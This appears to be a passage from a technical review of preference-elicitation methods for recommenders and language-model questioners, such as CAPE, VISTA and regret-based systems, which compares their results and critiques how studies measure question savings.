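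P(m | z, x) = Π P(v_c | c, z, x), multiplied over all criteria c,

where v_c is her preferred level of criterion c. The system learns these probabilities in advance from people whose complete profiles it has. When a new respondent answers a question, it updates its beliefs about z by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a letting agency has two equally common types of client. Of the first type, 80% want quiet and 70% want a garden. Of the second type, 20% want quiet and 10% want a garden. If a new client says she wants quiet, the probability that she is of the first type rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability that she wants a garden rises from 0.4 to 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.58, although nobody has asked her about gardens.

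CAPE has two main rules for choosing questions. *Uncertainty sampling* picks the criterion whose answer is hardest to predict, which in this example is quiet, since half of all clients want it. *Information gain* picks the criterion that reveals most about z, the client's type. Here it picks the garden, which gives 0.296 bits, compared with 0.278 for quiet.

For their main results, Bose and colleagues used a version with linear regression instead of client types. For each criterion, the system predicts the respondent's preferred level from her answers about the other criteria. It has about 12,000 parameters in total, while the language models it was compared with have eight billion.

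The test covered medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with 100 problems in each area and 50 simulated users per problem. CAPE asked five questions, choosing from 15 criteria. A typical user cared about two to four of these criteria. GPT-4.1 then wrote an explanation to suit the predicted profile and judged how well it suited the user. In the table, 0 is the score of an explanation written without information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written with the user's complete profile.

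| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with instructions to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| CollabLLM, trained for general interaction | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

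Bose and colleagues emphasise that CAPE averaged 80.8, against 68.5 for the model trained by reinforcement learning, which received a score only at the end of each conversation. But a system that asked nothing and gave everyone the average profile scored 75.5. CAPE's five questions therefore added about five points, roughly a fifth of the gap between the average profile's score and the score with complete knowledge.

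The average profile also accounts for much of the reported reduction in questions. Bose and colleagues say CAPE needs 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions than the trained model. The highest figure comes from the social and common-sense problems, where the trained model did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. In both areas, the average profile alone, before CAPE had asked any questions, scored higher than the trained model did after five.

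Choosing the questions carefully made very little difference. Random questions scored 0.01 lower than the best rule on the judge's five-point scale, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. By another measure, though, the best rule saved one question in six. Bose and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from inferring preferences the system didn't ask about.

The formula for uncertainty may be another reason. In the regression version, the variance of a predicted preference is zᵀΣz + σ², where z now encodes the answers so far, Σ is the uncertainty about the regression weights, and σ² is noise. The noise term stays the same however many answers the system has. The variance therefore reflects uncertainty about the weights, but not how much the system has yet to learn about this respondent, which is the quantity required for choosing the next question.

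The low scores of the two language models without access to preference data are weak evidence of how well current assistants would do. Both were versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, a small model from 2024. The one instructed to ask questions was also instructed to report only preferences that came up in the conversation, so it couldn't fill in the rest as CAPE did.

### Questions that predict particular answers

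CAPE tries to learn the whole profile, but a system may need only part of it. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, choose survey questions by how much they help to predict the answers to certain other questions, called targets. The score of question q is its *expected predictive information gain*:

H(y*) − Σ Pr(y) · H(y* | y), summed over all answers y to q,

where y* is the answer to a target question and H is entropy. If there are several targets, the score takes all of them into account.

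The example of the flats shows how this differs from ordinary information gain. Suppose all weights are equally likely and the system has to predict whether the respondent prefers A or B without asking her directly. Asking "A or C?" gives the most information about w, a full bit, but only 0.311 bits about the target. Asking "A or D?" gives slightly less information about w but 0.380 bits about the target. This is because A and B tie at a weight of 0.75, and A and D tie closer to that weight than A and C do.

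VISTA describes each respondent by 32 hidden numbers, which it estimates from her answers. It draws 64 samples from the posterior over these numbers to calculate the scores. It stops asking when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of the best score at the start. Xu and colleagues fit this fraction on a separate group of respondents. Another component uses the 32 numbers to adjust the internal workings of a language model, Llama 3, so that the model answers as the respondent would.

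Two of the three tests used real people's recorded answers. The World Values Survey covers subjects such as religion, politics and ethics, and PrimeX covers opinions and general beliefs about the world. The third test, Food2D, used simulated food preferences. The main competitor was computerised adaptive testing (CAT), a standard method from educational testing that places each respondent on a single scale and stops once it has estimated their position precisely enough. The table shows when each system stopped and how much of the improvement possible with a full set of answers it had achieved by then.

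| Data | VISTA: questions asked | VISTA: share of improvement | CAT: questions asked | CAT: share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 8.1 of 131 | 93.5% | 6.7 of 131 | 31.2% |
| PrimeX | 8.4 of 33 | 62.5% | 9.6–10 of 33 | 58.3% |
| Food2D | 14.7 of 20 | 95.6% | 10.0 of 20 | 93.4% |

VISTA is clearly better only on the World Values Survey, where its first two questions achieved 70% of the possible improvement. CAT's share there rises to 42.2% with its best stopping threshold, although according to an appendix to the paper it never exceeds 34.8%. On PrimeX the difference between the two systems is not statistically significant, and on Food2D CAT reached almost the same share of its own possible improvement as VISTA did, with about five fewer questions.

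These shares are also percentages of a small gain. In a related test on the World Values Survey, knowing roughly 130 of a respondent's answers raised prediction accuracy from 72.7% to 78.9%. VISTA's lead over CAT's best threshold was 1.65 percentage points.

On the World Values Survey, adaptive stopping asked an average of about two fewer questions per person than a fixed budget of ten. Asking all ten would have raised accuracy by 0.32 points (confidence interval −0.19 to 0.85), so the extra questions had no measurable benefit. But this doesn't show that stopping at different times for different people helps. The natural comparison for that is a fixed budget of eight, which Xu and colleagues didn't include. They used fixed budgets of one, two, five and ten.

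The language model plays a limited role in the questioning in both CAPE and VISTA. CAPE picks a criterion from a list and gets a rating in reply, and VISTA picks questions from an existing survey. Neither can discover a preference that its list or survey leaves out, such as wanting a balcony.

### Whether the questions matter to the decision

Learning about the respondent is useful only if it can change the recommendation, but none of these systems selects questions by EVOI. So OPEN and CAPE may ask about gardens even if no available flat has one. VISTA can avoid this if someone chooses targets relevant to the decision, such as whether the respondent would take each flat.

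A language model that picks its own questions has to choose which are worth asking, and different models choose differently. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, study this in interviews where no particular decision is at stake. They point out that learning whether a job candidate will relocate and learning whether she prefers coffee to tea can each give one bit of information, but a recruiter cares much more about the first.

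Researchers asked 11 publicly available models whether each of 142 short arguments on controversial subjects was worth pursuing for each of 71 interview topics. The score was the probability the model gave to the answer "Yes". Most correlations between two models' scores were between 0.2 and 0.6. All the models gave high scores to an argument about multi-party systems when that was the topic. When the topic was whether to oppose collectivism, three models gave the same argument at least 0.97, but the Qwen models gave it almost 0.

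De Lima and Yang then simulated 100-step interviews. At each step, the model scored seven arguments and the system asked about the highest-scoring one. Phi-4-mini covered 23 topics on average and Qwen2.5-14B covered 45, while random selection covered 33. If a letting agency changed its language model, its interviews could therefore go from covering a few topics in depth to covering many briefly, even with the same instructions.

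The instructions also matter. When told that repeated information was less valuable, Qwen2.5-14B gave arguments very similar to ones the respondent had already confirmed an average score of 0.26 with access to the earlier conversation and 0.82 without it. With a neutral prompt, the averages were 0.89 and 0.90, so access to the conversation was not enough to discourage repetition. Neither prompt had much effect on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. This fits a complaint by a participant in Handa and colleagues' study that GPT-4 kept asking the same question in the same way.

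But these results show only that the models behave differently, not which asks better questions. The simulated respondent decided by coin toss whether to confirm each argument, the models wrote no questions, and De Lima and Yang did not measure whether the answers improved a decision.

A model trained to ask better questions can also fail to adapt them to the user. The model that Bose and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning asked eight simulated users the same first three questions about a medical problem, although their preferences differed. On the mathematical problems, its next question never depended on the user's answer. With three relevant criteria out of 15, five random questions would find one on average, so a fixed sequence wastes most of the questions when only a few are allowed. Asking can even make the answer worse. In PrefDisco, an evaluation of leading models that Bose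 and colleagues cite, 29% of attempts to find out a user's preferences led to an answer that suited the user less well than a generic one.

### Leading questions

An explicit list of comparisons can favour one answer through its order or framing, but a language model can also attribute preferences to respondents that they never expressed. Bose and colleagues trained another version of their questioner to converse in ordinary sentences. In the example they print, every question refers to a preference the user had supposedly already expressed. One begins "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference", although the user had said nothing of the kind. The simulated user, a language model instructed to be cooperative, went along with these claims, so nothing in the training discouraged them. A real respondent might object, or might assume she had said it and answer accordingly.

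OPEN's invented examples could lead it to wrong conclusions about a person's preferences. If a question comparing science and politics uses an article about space travel to illustrate science, someone may choose the article because she likes space travel. The system would then raise the weight of science in general, because its model contains nothing more specific.

Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering GPT-4's questions with the share among those who wrote a paragraph instead. They found no effect. However, each group had only 20–30 people, so if opinion is evenly divided, the share in one group has a standard error of about ten percentage points. The comparison would also miss any effect that pushed some people towards yes and others towards no. Participants did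 report that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This is a benefit, but it is also one way preferences can form during questioning.

### Stated uncertainty

To decide when to stop asking questions, a system needs probabilities that are *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives a 70% probability occur about 70% of the time. In the GATE experiments, GPT-4 stated a probability for each prediction, and its score was the average probability it gave to the respondent's actual answer. This measure rewards overconfidence, so a good score is not evidence of calibration. If the chance of a yes is really 70%, a model that gives yes a probability of 70% scores 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one that gives it 100% scores 0.7.

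Other evidence suggests that a language model's raw probabilities need correction. Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3's probabilities were poorly calibrated, and used other respondents' answers to adjust them separately for each survey question. De Lima and Yang warn that their scores can't be compared across models. When they replaced "Yes" with "Valuable" as the positive answer, most models still ranked the arguments in a similar order, but the correlation between Gemma 4's two rankings was only 0.46.

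An explicit posterior can mislead too. On the World Values Survey, CAT stopped after 6.7 questions because it had placed each respondent precisely on its single scale, but one scale captures little of how people differ across religion, politics and ethics. VISTA's stopping rule avoids part of this problem because it only compares each score with the best score at the start, so the scores don't have to be correct in absolute terms. But the rule doesn't limit how much the respondent could still lose. For the flats, the agency could learn from it that further questions had become much less informative than the first, but not whether the recommended flat might be 0.1 or 3 worse than her favourite.

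## Testing whether a procedure saves questions

Most papers on elicitation claim that their procedure needs fewer questions than others do. That claim depends on what the researchers measured, which procedures they compared it with and who answered the questions.

### What to measure

Suppose a respondent with w = 0.6 has answered one question about the four flats, choosing B over C. Her answer implies that w is between 1/3 and 1, and the system recommends B, which is her favourite. The usual measures give different results for how much the system has achieved.

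| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed regret | 2 | The recommendation may already be right |
| Actual loss | 0 | The system may have been lucky, and cannot tell |
| Error in the estimated weight | 0.07 | Whether the error changes the recommendation |
| Pairs of flats in a known order | 2 of 6 | Whether the other pairs matter to the choice |
| Number of questions | 1 | How hard the question was |
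| Time and effort | A few seconds | How good the recommendation is |

The question improved the guarantee by halving minimax regret from 4 to 2, but it did not reduce the actual loss, because the system would have recommended B anyway.

Viappiani and Boutilier measured both actual loss and guaranteed regret on a database of 187 student rentals with ten features each. Their regret-based system asked simulated students to choose from three rentals at a time. Actual loss reached zero after about 25 questions, and guaranteed regret after about 35. The two measures can rank procedures differently. For the first 35 questions, a simple strategy that always showed the three rentals with the lowest max regret reduced guaranteed regret no faster than random questions did, yet it recommended fairly good rentals.

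An accurate estimate of the weights doesn't ensure a good recommendation either. If the system estimates 0.4 for a respondent whose weight is 0.6, it still recommends B and she loses nothing. If it estimates 0.3 for someone whose weight is 0.15, the error is smaller, but the system recommends D instead of C and she loses 0.4.

Rank agreement counts a mistake at the top of the list the same as one at the bottom. The respondent with w = 0.6 ranks the flats B, A, D, C. The rankings A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D each get five of the six pairs right, but taking the top flat from the first would leave her 1.2 worse off, while she would lose nothing with the second because it still puts B first.

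Some researchers, such as Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025) in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, report loss as a percentage of the best option's utility, called the *regret ratio*. If the respondent gets A instead of B, her regret ratio is 1.2/7.2, or 17%. If every flat were worth 10 more to her, the ratio would be 1.2/17.2, or 7%, although she would lose the same amount. So we can't compare regret ratios from studies that put the zero of the utility scale in different places.

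Counting questions can also mislead when the questions differ in size. Viappiani and Boutilier's system brought the guaranteed regret to zero after about 20 questions when it showed five rentals at a time, and after about 35 when it showed three. But the respondent has to read up to 100 descriptions in the first case and up to 105 in the second, so the larger questions save little work if most of the work is reading.

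Waiting time also matters, and published figures may leave out part of it. The faster versions of one Bayesian system took about a tenth of a second or less to choose a question, but every four to eight questions the system also had to draw new samples from the posterior, which took 30 to 60 seconds.

### Budgets and baselines

A fair test would follow six rules:

1. Give every procedure the same number of questions of the same kind, and let it recommend the same number of options.
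2. Include three baselines: no questions, random questions and a good fixed questionnaire.
3. Report the results after every question, not only after the last.
4. Simulate some respondents whose preferences don't fit the system's model.
5. Vary how often respondents make mistakes, and what kind.
6. Check the system's predictions against choices by real people that it has not seen.

The flats show why the baselines matter. The table gives the average loss if all weights are equally likely and all answers are correct.

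| Procedure | After one question | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Random comparisons | 0.399 | 0.205 |
| Best fixed questionnaire | 0.271 | 0.021 |
| Adaptive, by highest EVOI | 0.271 | 0.007 |

Testing only the adaptive procedure would not show how much of its benefit comes from adapting the questions to the answers. Two adaptive questions remove 99% of the loss, compared with 98% for the best two fixed questions and 78% for two random ones. Nearly all of the adaptive procedure's advantage over random questions therefore comes from picking good questions, and very little from adapting them.

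It is easy to forget to include a baseline that asks no questions. In the tests by Bose and colleagues, this baseline was the average profile, and comparing CAPE with it showed how little CAPE's five questions had added. They also measured *adaptivity*, the share of cases in which different answers lead to different next questions. This measure can identify a system that asks everyone the same questions, but it doesn't show that the questions are useful, since a system that picked questions at random would also score well.

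Unequal stopping rules can make a saving look much larger than it is. Liao and colleagues developed FHDR, a procedure for catalogues with a hundred or more attributes. In simulations with 100 attributes, it found the respondent's favourite in 29 to 42 questions, while an older procedure, UtilityApprox, took about 1,100. But FHDR stopped as soon as it could prove that one option was the favourite, while UtilityApprox had to continue until the remaining ranges of all the weights added up to less than a billionth, or until it had asked 10,000 questions. Some of the difference therefore comes from the stopping rules, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

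The size of the final list also matters. Early in the same experiments, each procedure returned 30 options, and the regret ratio depended on the best of them. Later, FHDR and UtilityApprox returned only one, and UtilityApprox's regret ratio rose even though it had more answers to work with. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this curve mixes the effects of having more answers and returning a shorter list.

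They also report that FHDR had the lowest regret ratio in over 60% of runs in one comparison, but they counted the faster procedure as the winner when two tied. When both procedures find the respondent's favourite, this figure therefore reflects only computing time.

Comparing procedures at a single question count can be misleading, because the ranking may change as the system asks more questions. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's experiments, the system configured a product with 15 yes-or-no attributes by asking about two configurations at a time. The method that found the best pair for each question was ahead for the first 30 questions. Simpler methods, including the current solution strategy, then overtook it, which shows that choosing the best pair for each question doesn't always produce the best sequence of questions.

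Comparing procedures on the same people also helps. Xu and colleagues tested adaptive stopping and fixed budgets on the same users with the same trained model, so differences between groups of users could not explain the result.

### Simulated respondents

Simulation is the only test in which the researcher knows the respondent's true utility function and can calculate the respondent's actual loss. It is also easy to repeat many times. But if the researcher draws the simulated respondents from the system's own model, none of them will have a preference that the system can't represent.

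For example, if the respondent who wanted a balcony has w = 0.55 and gives flat D 2 extra points for its balcony, D is worth 7.7 to her, B 7.1, A 5.5 and C 4.5. In the adaptive procedure, she answers "B or C?" and "A or B?", choosing B both times. The system recommends B and calculates an expected loss of 0.017, but her actual loss is 0.6. Simulations that vary only w would never include her, however many respondents they used.

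The system's assumptions can also enter the test through its prior. In Viappiani and Boutilier's simulations where respondents made no mistakes, the Bayesian system started with the same distribution that generated the respondents' utility functions. When each question compared two rentals, the system found the best rental in roughly 10 to 15 questions. This shows how the method performs with a perfect prior, which no letting agency has.

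FHDR depends on an even stronger assumption. Each question shows two options described by at most seven attributes, and the respondent can reply that none of these attributes matters to her, in which case the system drops them all. This works very well for the simulated respondents, who care about two to five attributes and give all the others a weight of exactly zero.

Liao and colleagues support this assumption with a survey of 30 people, in which more than 80% said they had considered at most five attributes when comparing options. But people can ignore an attribute when comparing a few options and still give it some weight. If three of 100 attributes mattered a lot and the other 97 had a weight of 0.002 each, those 97 would still make up 19% of the total weight. A respondent could call them irrelevant in good faith, but the system would then permanently lose that information. Simulations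 with many small weights would show how much this matters.

The respondents' error rate can change which procedure needs fewer questions. Viappiani and Boutilier compared a greedy method with a local search that starts from randomly sampled utility functions and improves the question step by step. When respondents made few mistakes, the greedy method found the best rental in about 5 questions and the local search in about 8. When they made more mistakes, the greedy method needed about 12 questions and the local search about 10. On a database of 506 houses with the higher error rate, the greedy method usually found the best house but got stuck on a worse one in a few runs. Each figure comes from only 20 simulated respondents, so the numbers are rough.

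Invented options can be as unrepresentative as invented respondents. Liao and colleagues tested how well their procedure could pick a list without asking any questions. On randomly generated options, its lists of 20 had an average regret ratio of 0.143, hardly better than the 0.148 for random lists. On real records of basketball players, its lists had about a tenth of the regret of random lists. Attributes in real catalogues are often related, which can make the task much easier or harder than with random data.

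### Choices the system has not seen

Researchers don't know a real person's utility function, so they can't calculate how much utility she loses. They can instead hold out some of her choices, train the system on the rest, and count how many of the held-out choices it predicts correctly.

Testing on held-out choices only works if the system has no part in selecting them. If it can pick pairs in which it rates one option far above the other, it will predict most of the choices correctly after almost any set of questions. The short test in the study of controller vibrations had this weakness.

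A test also has to allow for the respondent's own inconsistency. If her answers match her real preferences 90% of the time, no system can be expected to predict more than 90% of her choices. Asking some held-out questions twice helps estimate this limit. If her mistakes are independent, her two answers would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A system that predicted 88% of her choices correctly would be close to the 90% limit.

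Even a good score on random pairs doesn't show that the recommendation is good. Researchers can test this more directly by letting the respondent look through the whole catalogue after the session and checking whether she switches to another option. This is practical for a few dozen flats. For larger catalogues, they can show her the recommended option alongside several strong alternatives chosen by other procedures, without saying which is which.

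Recorded answers, like those in the prenatal study, reflect real preferences, but they stay the same even if the procedure's questions would tire a live respondent or their order would affect her answers. A procedure that asks difficult questions may therefore do better in a test with recorded answers than in a live session.

### People using complete systems

There are very few studies in which people use a complete regret-based system to make a choice of their own. The two described here had 40 and 30 participants.

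In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) had 40 people use UTPREF, a program that helps students find rental accommodation. It represents the user's preferences with a generalized additive model in which many values are still unknown, and it recommends a rental by minimax regret. The researchers concluded that minimax regret was effective at finding good rentals and that users found it understandable and appealing.

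They also tested whether questions about a few attributes have to specify what the respondent should assume about related attributes, as the theory of these models requires. Simpler questions that left this unspecified worked just as well, which is useful for designers because they are easier to read. But with 40 participants, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

In the study by Liao and colleagues, 30 people looked for a car in a database of 5,500 vehicles with 57 attributes. Each participant used both FHDR and an older procedure, UH-Random, without being told which was the researchers' own. For UH-Random, they first had to pick two to seven attributes that mattered to them, while FHDR inferred these attributes from their comparisons. Liao and colleagues conclude that picking attributes in advance can be a burden.

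However, the same 30 people had supplied the survey answers that support FHDR's main assumption, so the study is not an independent check of it. The study also left out UtilityApprox because nobody would answer the more than 1,000 questions it requires. The study therefore compares two ways of asking, and can't confirm the large saving in questions over UtilityApprox found in the simulations.

Elaborate methods don't always outperform simple ones when people try them. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2008) had 32 participants put holidays in order with several techniques, including one based on navigation and one based on emotional responses. Participants preferred the traditional approach of rating each property, which also produced one of the most accurate orderings. The researchers calculated these orderings with a lexicographic rule, which compares options on the most important property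 first and uses the next one only to break ties. A different technique might have done better under another rule, but plain ratings are clearly worth including as a baseline.

Other recent studies measure what people think of the questions. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) asked online workers to rate four feedback methods on three criteria: mental effort, expressiveness and trust. Workers had to answer at least three of five screening questions correctly to take part, which removed people who didn't understand the task. A public website can't screen its users this way, so they may find the questions harder. The trust rating measured whether participants believed their results were optimal, so a system that presented wrong results confidently could also score well.

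*When and How to Ask* (2026) showed people eight dialogues with a recommender system and let them choose its next question. Early in the conversation, they mostly chose questions about attributes over questions about particular items, but their choices changed later. A system that always asks the same kind of question may therefore annoy people at some point. The study did not measure which questions led to better recommendations.

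Researchers can calculate the actual loss in a study with real people if they tell participants what to want. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants taught a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. The researchers told them in advance that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid a laptop and a person. Participants answered ten comparison queries for each of two tasks and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. Like the job-search experiment, this design tests whether people can answer the questions accurately, but not whether they know their own preferences.
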